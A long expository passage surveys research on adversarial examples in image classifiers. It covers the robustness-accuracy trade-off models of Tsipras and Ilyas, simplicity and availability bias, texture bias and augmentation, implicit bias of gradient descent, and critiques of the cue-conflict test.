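A one-step attack only has to push the score in roughly the right direction, so it can succeed even when the linear estimate is poor. The success of such attacks is therefore weak evidence for the linear explanation. The explanation also starts from the classifier's weights and does not cover why a classifier would rely on thousands of faint patterns.

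### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

The data may supply the reason. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a two-class task in which faint evidence is well worth using. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, independently of the others.

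With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. This is only 6% of a feature's ordinary standard deviation, but it moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average is now three standard deviations on the wrong side, and its sign is right 0.13% of the time. The more features the classifier averages, the more accurate it is and the more completely the attack defeats it:

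| Weak features averaged | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The strong feature stays reliable under the attack because a shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Combining all the features with the best possible weights raises accuracy on unaltered data to about 99.95%, but accuracy under the attack falls to about 0.6% because the weak features outweigh the strong one in almost every example.

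Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the problem in this task. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction e of unaltered examples, its robust accuracy is at most e · p/(1 − p) for any budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19e, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof relies on the fact that the shifted weak features of one class look exactly like the unshifted weak features of the other. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

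e = 0.95a + 0.05b

Suppose the attacker shifts the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right. The result is indistinguishable from an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would get the unaltered one wrong, which happens at the rate b. By the same reasoning, it is right at the rate a on attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under attack is

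0.95b + 0.05a

which cannot be more than 19 times e. A very accurate classifier has to trust the weak features in the 5% of cases where the strong one is wrong, and this lets the attack succeed in most of the other 95%.

Adversarial training changes which features are useful to a classifier. For a linear classifier, the attack lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a weak feature raises that score by η on average, but the attack lowers it by ε, so the weight helps under attack only if η is larger than ε. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training with a perturbation size of 2η or more gives the weak features zero weight, at least for one standard type of linear classifier. With standard training and slightly more informative weak features, the same type of classifier has over 99% accuracy on unaltered data but under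 1% when attacked.

They observed a similar threshold in linear classifiers that tell MNIST 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 41.08 to 13.69, so a perturbation of 0.2 could move the score by at most 2.7 instead of 8.2. At least on this small problem, standard training on only a few of the best-correlated pixels was enough to produce a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one.

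The task also explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, since the same shift fools every classifier that uses the weak features. But the calculation depends on the weak features being independent. If the noise in every pair of them had a correlation of 0.01, averaging all 10,000 would give an accuracy of about 62%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so if the weak features of real images resemble this model, they are more likely to be patterns across many pixels than single pixel values.

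### A mismatch between two distances

A classifier can be just as vulnerable with only two features, as a model by Ilyas and colleagues shows. Each class follows a normal distribution, with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The most accurate rule predicts the sign of

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

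When the features vary independently, this rule weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A feature with a small mean can therefore get a large weight if it varies very little.

Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the two features have variances of 1 and 0.001. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.001 = 100. This classifier is right about 99.95% of the time. A typical point of the positive class, (1, 0.1), has a score of 1 + 10 = 11. Lowering its second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the score by 20, to −9. If the attacker does this to every positive example, and the reverse to every negative one, accuracy falls to about 0.3%.

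A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is about 84% accurate, and shifting the second coordinate has no effect on it. If the attacker shifts the first coordinate by 0.2 instead, accuracy drops only to about 79%.

The attack affects the two coordinates so differently because its size is measured by the ℓ2 norm, which counts a change of 0.2 the same in any direction. The Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ), instead measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. By this measure, the shift in the first coordinate is 0.2, while the shift in the second is 6.3, almost the full distance of 6.6 between the class means. The average of the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues is similar, since its standard deviation is only 0.01 and the attacker can move it by 0.06.

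Ilyas and colleagues prove three results about this model. In the first, the attacker pays a penalty for larger perturbations, set by a constant C. The loss that the attack adds for a model fitted by standard training is

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where d is the number of features, I is the identity matrix, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, this is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. With C = 2,000, the variances of 1 and 0.001 give an added loss of about 3.0. Sharing the same total variance equally between the two features reduces this to about 0.004.

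The second theorem describes what robust training learns. The estimated means stay the same, but the covariance matrix becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where 1/λ starts at zero and grows with the budget, for budgets up to some limit. This treats the data as more variable than they are, especially in directions where they vary little. With 1/λ = 0.1, for example, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.11, and the weights change from (1, 100) to about (0.84, 0.90). Accuracy on unaltered data falls from 99.95% to about 87%, but accuracy after the shift in the second coordinate rises from 0.3% to about 81%.

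The third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible means, robust training reduces the angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class means. In the example, the angle shrinks from about 84 degrees to 41. Tsipras and colleagues had observed a similar effect in image networks, where the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible structure, while those of standard networks look like noise.

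These theorems concern how well the model fits the distribution of each class, not how many classification errors it makes. The attacker they assume pushes a point away from the mean of its own class, which does not always bring it closer to the other class. The second theorem also applies to a slightly simplified version of the problem. The worked example therefore shows more directly how a classifier fails.

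### The argument for a trade-off

Both models suggest that robustness costs accuracy. The argument has three premises:

1. Some features that predict the label are non-robust at the given budget.
2. These features contain information about the label that the robust features lack, so the most accurate classifier uses them.
3. A robust classifier cannot rely on them, because an attacker could reverse them.

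A robust classifier must therefore be less accurate on unaltered data than the best non-robust one. Applying this to photographs requires assuming that they resemble the models in these respects.

Tsipras and colleagues designed their task to satisfy the premises, so the strong feature alone cannot exceed 95% accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly claims only that the trade-off exists for some data distributions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for simplified transformer networks that learn to classify from examples in their input. Except in a special case, adversarial training reduces their accuracy on unaltered data by a fixed amount, even with unlimited examples.

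Measurements on real images fit the argument. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each at its own budget:

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.20% | 0.00% at 8/255 |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy. On MNIST, training at a small ℓ2 budget of 0.5 slightly raised accuracy on unaltered digits, from 99.31% to 99.41%. It also helped when training images were scarce. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations tended to fool the more accurate ones. Comparisons like this show that accuracy and robustness often conflict in practice, but they cannot show that the conflict is unavoidable.

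### Classifiers that are both accurate and robust

The weakest premise is that non-robust features add information that robust ones lack. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the non-robust feature predicts the label but the classifier does not need it. Many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Standard training finds one that relies on the non-robust feature, while robust training finds one that ignores it and is also perfectly robust.

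Non-robust features can make a trained classifier vulnerable even when a robust one would be just as accurate, as a small change to the earlier worked example shows. Suppose the first coordinate is always 1 or −1 and the second is always 0.1 or −0.1, both according to the label. Weights of (1, 100) and (1, 0) both give perfect accuracy. Shifting the second coordinate by 0.2 can change the first classifier's answer but has no effect on the second's.

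Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their task assumes no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. They add that even if such a classifier exists for photographs, current networks may still depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy when adversarial training removes those features.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether image classes are too close together for a robust classifier to exist. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one in a different class. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, or about 54 pixel levels, compared with a usual perturbation budget of 8. Two other datasets contained a few duplicate or very noisy images with conflicting labels. Apart from those images, their classes were also separated by more than twice the budget.

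When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation of size r. It only has to assign each image to the nearest class, measured to the closest image that class could contain. A perturbation of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other. This result doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues because the task uses normal distributions, which have no outer limit, so its two classes overlap.

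The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could belong to each class. With a finite training set, a new photograph of a cat could be closer to a photograph of a dog than to any cat photograph in the set. Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also easy to satisfy, since two images are at least 54 levels apart if a single pixel value differs by 54. The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists for these images, but not that a network could learn it from them.

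Yang and colleagues' own networks still lost accuracy when trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered test images was 93.81% with standard training and 83.51% with adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly, but only 43.51% of test images. It could therefore fit the training set accurately and robustly, but much of this did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, helped somewhat. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one robust method with dropout reached 95.19% on unaltered images and 55.22% under attack, compared with 96.66% and 1.52% for standard training with dropout.

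This suggests that at least part of the loss comes from too little data or a weakness in training. Tsipras and colleagues cite a theoretical example by Schmidt and colleagues in which robust classification needs many more training examples than ordinary classification, but a classifier with unlimited data could be both robust and accurate.

In a more recent reply, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems with classifiers flexible enough to draw boundaries of any shape. They prove that the robust boundary stays within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate boundary, or to √ε when the most accurate boundary is less regular. They contrast this with earlier incompatibility results, which concern less flexible classifiers. But a small shift in the boundary can still cause a large loss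 of accuracy. In the two-Gaussian example, a boundary based on the second coordinate alone would misclassify half of one class if it moved by 0.1.

Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it one of the most important flaws of adversarial training, but also cites theoretical work casting doubt on whether it is unavoidable. Better methods have narrowed the gap without closing it. Tsipras and colleagues found a gap of almost 13 percentage points on unaltered images. At the same perturbation budget, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list is about 6 points less accurate on such images than the best undefended classifier, which still means about 13 times as many errors.

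## Why training picks up cues that people ignore

In the task that Tsipras and colleagues designed, a classifier must use the faint cues to be accurate. With photographs, a network can usually reach similar accuracy using several different combinations of cues. For example, a cat's outline, the texture of its fur and the sofa behind it may all predict "cat". The combination the network learns depends on the loss, the training images and the way gradient descent searches for weights.

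### What the average loss measures

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a network gives the correct class, and has no term for whether people find the network's features meaningful. Two networks that give the correct class the same probability on every training image therefore have equal losses, even if one responds to the outline and the other to a watermark.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour gives the right answer for every animal except polar bears, while shape gives the right answer almost every time. If one training image in 100 shows a polar bear, switching from colour to shape can correct at most 1% of the answers, so the training loss puts little pressure on the network to switch.

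The order in which a network learns cues also matters. In a two-class network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Early in training, p is about 0.5, so the gradient is about 0.5. Once one cue has raised p to 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, so training does very little to teach the network a second cue that predicts the same labels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical account by Pezeshki and colleagues in which minimising cross-entropy captures only some of the predictive features.

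### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions even when more complex ones also fit the data. To measure it, Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its best decision boundary needs, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

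Their main synthetic dataset has one linear feature and 49 more complex "5-slab" features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Randomising the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Randomising all the slab features at once left its answers, and even its scores, essentially unchanged. The result was the same for three types of network, and one type still relied on the single linear feature when there were 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the slab features, so these were not too hard to learn.

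They repeated the test with pictures that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph, a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and randomising the photograph had no effect. Yet GoogLeNet, trained only on the photographs, classified 95.4% of them correctly.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues predict the label better. In another dataset, the linear feature was right 95% of the time, while each of many 7-slab features was right 100% of the time. Networks trained on it scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the linear feature was randomised. Shah and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings and found none that changed this.

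Relying on one cue makes a network easier to attack. A network that uses a single feature of the first dataset can be fooled by a perturbation of fixed size, however many features the dataset has. Fooling a classifier that averaged all d features would take a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm grows with √d, because the attacker would have to shift a large share of them. When a single perturbation was designed to fool DenseNet121 on all images in the digit-and-photograph task, 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

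In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, averaging many features made the classifier easier to attack, because each feature was weak enough for the attacker to reverse within the allowed perturbation. Here, each feature separates the classes widely on its own, so spreading the decision over many of them means the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

Simple features can still be meaningful, however. A person would probably also sort the digit-and-photograph pictures by the digit. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious features in real photographs, those that play no part in determining the label, are usually the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such studies used partly artificial images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with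 a single hidden layer.

The bias is not absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and finds networks that use the photograph, by treating the largest components of a network's weights as its most important features. A preference for simple functions also helps networks classify new images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that strengthening this preference improves performance on image tasks, and examines how its role differs across types of task.

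Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should give up a simple cue. They treat learning as compression, in which the best rule minimises the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes on the training labels. A rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per label. If a perfect rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes smaller after about 35,000 images. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the same sequence as ideal compressors. However, if the simple cue is right on every training image, the complex rule's total always stays larger, and adding more images of the same kind will not change that.

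### Predictivity and availability

A cue can also be easy to learn because the image contains a lot of it. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

They built datasets in which they could set the two separately. Each example starts from two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, whose signs indicate the label. The core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut is right at most that often. Each number is then stretched along its own random direction, w, in an input of 100 values:

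x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Increasing the factor α makes a feature more available without making it more predictive. The networks were trained on 3,200 examples and tested on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. Shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much more a network's answers follow the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier's answers do.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, bias increased with the number of layers. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

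Hermann and colleagues found the same result with images of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape helped predict the label, and the researchers varied the shapes' sizes. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label more reliably.

Their theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the linear case, amplification doesn't affect which feature the network is more sensitive to. With ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the feature's mean, which rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is over 1.24 times the other's.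 The proof uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theory gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

Hermann and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds against land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label while making the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. It recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took the colour out of the background. Networks may therefore rely on the background partly because it fills so much of the frame.

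The bias towards available cues can explain why a classifier fails when a cow stands on a beach, but it explains less about invisible perturbations. Amplifying a feature makes it larger in the input, so an attacker needs a larger change to reverse it. A faint high-frequency pattern is not available in this sense.

Availability is also hard to define outside a synthetic dataset. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several different criteria, such as low frequency and how easily a linear classifier can extract the feature from an untrained network. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are hard to separate in practice. The measure could also miss a shortcut when the network learned another one first.

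### How altering the training images changes the cues

Networks may learn texture because their design favours it or because it helps them classify the training images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first checked whether networks can learn shape when the labels require it. One dataset contained Navon figures, large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so the shape cue (the large letter) and the texture cue (the small ones) differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter than the small ones.

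Augmentation alters training images at random so that a network sees more variety. The standard method for ImageNet cuts out a random region, which may be as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat often contains fur but only part of the outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue during training.

To measure the effect, they tested the networks on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures with conflicting shape and texture. They calculated shape bias, the percentage of answers that matched the shape out of all those that matched either the shape or the texture. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the three other networks they tested also shifted towards shape. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

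Other alterations make texture or colour less reliable. Blur removes fine grain, noise covers it, and colour distortion changes hues while leaving outlines in place. Applied separately to half of the training images, these three raised the shape bias to between 25.2% and 30.7%. Rotating images by quarter turns had no such effect. The gains added up when the researchers combined the alterations:

| Training of ResNet-50, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
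|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

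Shape bias can rise just because a network gives fewer texture answers, so the separate columns for shape and texture answers matter. Sobel filtering, which keeps mainly edges, raised shape bias to 24.8%, but shape answers increased by only about one percentage point while texture answers fell by almost ten. With the full combination, shape answers more than tripled. That network also recognised 30.5% of hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects, compared with 22.4% for the baseline.

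Changing the network or the training objective had smaller effects, and with standard augmentation all the versions still chose texture more often than shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that much of the difference between networks and people may come from the images they see. The fall of 5.5 points in ImageNet accuracy fits this view, since it suggests that texture helps with ImageNet's labels, many of which are dog breeds with similar shapes.

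### The bias of gradient descent

Even when the data contain good robust features, training may combine them badly. Many settings of the weights usually classify every training image correctly, and gradient descent tends to arrive at some of these rather than others. This tendency is called its implicit bias.

For certain networks, earlier theorems describe the end point. They cover gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and two common losses, including cross-entropy for two classes. If training goes on after the network classifies every example correctly, the direction of its weights θ approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

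minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here N(x) is the network's score and y is +1 or −1. The goal of training is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, which is the most robust choice, but the same is not true of a network with a hidden layer.

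*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the problem with d training examples at right angles to one another, each of length √d, half in each class. One network has a hidden unit for each example, with a threshold that keeps the unit switched off for all the others. Changing its answer takes a perturbation of length √d/2. A second network has the same units without thresholds and with weights half as large, and it still gives every example a score of exactly 1. Its smaller weights make it the better solution to the minimisation problem. But for any given example, the units for all the other examples are at the point of switching on, so a perturbation of length only 2√2 can change the answer by slightly raising each unit of the wrong class. With d = 3,072, the two lengths are about 27.7 and 2.8.

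Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width. It assumes that the training examples have length √d, that neither class is very small and that the examples are nearly orthogonal, which limits their number m. Under these conditions, there is a network that resists perturbations proportional to √d, but gradient flow leads to one that fails under a perturbation proportional to √(d/m). The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on every training example and every network that gradient flow could reach, which gives another explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

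Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with many more examples than the theorem allows. A single small perturbation still flipped the classification of every example whose score was close to the minimum, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. They had assigned the labels at random, so the networks were brittle even though the data contained no general pattern to learn.

The theorem concerns only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres must have length √d and be nearly orthogonal, and the training set must be large enough to include examples from every cluster. The trained network classifies new examples accurately, but a perturbation of size proportional to √(d/k) flips its predictions on nearly all of them, even though a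 robust network exists here too.

### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe how each hidden unit's weights in such a task become close to an average of all the cluster centres in one class, instead of each unit learning a single cluster. Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured this in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* and calculated how large a perturbation each kind of network withstands.

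Suppose the data form ten clusters with orthogonal centres, μ₁ to μ₁₀, each of length √d. The first five clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. If we ignore the noise within clusters, an averaging network needs only two units. The positive unit adds up how strongly the input matches μ₁ to μ₅, and the negative unit does the same for μ₆ to μ₁₀. For the input μ₁, the positive unit gives 1 and the negative unit gives 0.

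The attacker subtracts a tenth of every positive centre and adds a tenth of every negative one. The input now contains 0.9 of μ₁, −0.1 of each of the other four positive centres and 0.1 of each negative centre. The positive unit gives 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the negative unit gives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The scores are tied, so any further change in the same direction flips the answer. The perturbation is the sum of ten orthogonal vectors of length 0.1√d, so its length is √10 × 0.1√d, or about 0.32√d. For k clusters, the same calculation gives a length of √(d/k).

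A network that keeps the clusters apart can measure the match with each one, set any match below zero to zero, and square the rest before adding them up for each class. After the same attack, the positive side scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the negative side scores 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, so the answer does not change. To reach a tie, the attacker has to move the input halfway to a cluster centre of the other class, for example to 0.5μ₁ + 0.5μ₆. That perturbation has length √(d/2), or about 0.71√d, however many clusters there are.

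Both networks fail at 0.71√d with two clusters, but the averaging network fails at 0.10√d with 100. Each centre is a strong feature, but an attacker can combine small contributions from all of them to fool the averaging network.

Besides having separate units, the network has to suppress weak matches. If the ten units are ordinary ReLUs without thresholds or squaring, weak matches still add up, and a change of about 0.41√d produces a tie. Min and Vidal propose an activation function that suppresses weak matches and argue, partly by proof and partly by experiment, that gradient flow then learns the clusters separately.

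### Finer labels

Finer labels can also separate the clusters. Li and colleagues prove that if each training example is labelled with its cluster rather than just its class, gradient descent learns one cluster centre per unit. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d, the best possible rate.

They also construct a counterexample in which a network identifies every cluster correctly but can be fooled by a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k). Each of its units responds to its own cluster's centre and, more weakly, to all the other centres in the same class. Finer labels therefore allow a robust solution but don't guarantee one, so the result depends on gradient descent finding it.

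Li and colleagues tested the idea on real images. They trained ResNet-18 networks to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Some networks were trained with two labels and others with all ten. For the ten-label networks, the researchers combined the ten scores into a two-way answer. These networks had higher robust accuracy on both datasets as the perturbations grew.

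Detailed labels do not solve the problem, since networks with standard training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes are still easy to fool. Finer labels might even encourage networks to use fine detail, if telling two breeds of dog apart depends on their fur. In the cluster model, every finer label corresponds to a strong feature, but this may not be true of photographs.

### How far the theorems reach

The proofs need conditions that ordinary image collections do not meet. Li and colleagues require d to be at least proportional to k¹⁰, which for ten clusters means ten billion inputs, up to a constant factor. They also fix the second layer's weights, start the first layer from very small values and require exactly orthogonal centres. However, their result applies to ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, and their simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 inputs showed the same averaging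 far outside the range the proof covers.

Frei and colleagues allow many more clusters for a given d, but their condition is still strict at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. If the centres are exactly orthogonal and each cluster is very compact, with a standard deviation of 1/√d per input, the condition permits at most nine clusters, and if the standard deviation is 1, it permits none. The condition also implies that a linear classifier could separate the classes, which is not true of most photographs.

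The sizes of the perturbations do not match well either. In the ten-cluster example with d = 3,072, it takes a perturbation of length about 17.5 to make the averaging network fail. Typical CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, are roughly half as long as the model's centres, so the equivalent length would be about 9. The usual ℓ2 limit on perturbations is 0.5. Averaging over ten classes could explain only a small part of the brittleness of real networks, unless they also average over hundreds or thousands of smaller features within each class. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many local, meaningful features into a fragile feature, but their theorem does not cover this.

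Results about the boundary that training would eventually reach may also mislead, because real training stops earlier. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two hidden units and two training examples, for which gradient descent moves towards the most robust boundary. For almost every starting point, the boundary's distance from that position shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. A network could remain less robust than necessary throughout a realistic training run, even where gradient descent is biased towards a robust boundary.

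## Texture and fine detail: what the tests measure

The theorems about gradient descent start from a list of features, but photographs don't come with one, so researchers have to infer from a network's answers which cues it uses. The standard method for texture is the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Several groups have since argued that the test measures something other than reliance on texture.

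### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday classes, such as cat, car and bottle. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, keeping only images that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They then combined objects with textures using style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's responses to it match the responses to the object photograph at each position, and the statistics of those responses, ignoring position, match those for the texture picture. This produced 1,280 images, almost all with the shape of one class and the texture of another.

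Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the researchers grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16. The score is shape bias, as in the augmentation experiments:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of shape and texture answers. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all convolutional, scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

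The same networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. That result is hard to interpret, because their training data contained no such pictures and they might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of image. Style transfer was a compromise that kept the images closer to ordinary photographs.

To test whether a ResNet-50 could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the class. The BagNet with 9 × 9 patches, which had done well on ordinary ImageNet, placed the correct class in its top five for only 10.0% of these images, while a full ResNet-50 did so for 79.0%. The ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the training images rather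 than the network's design. Hermann and colleagues later found a consistent result by changing how training images are cropped and distorted.

### Faults in the images and the score

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test's design favoured the result it produced. The transferred "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline. It covers the whole picture, including the background, while the evidence for the shape class is confined to the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards the shape when they were unsure.

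The textures are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes from the cue-conflict test and 0.29 for the textures. People who can't tell what a texture is meant to be are unlikely to choose it, so part of the human score of 95.9% may reflect unreadable textures.

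The shape bias formula ignores how often a network gives neither the shape nor the texture answer. A network that gives the shape answer on 8% of images and the texture answer on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gives them on 80% and 20%. The score can also rise mainly because texture answers become rarer, as with Sobel filtering. This also happened when Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside ResNets with fewer and fewer bits. Shape bias rose while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

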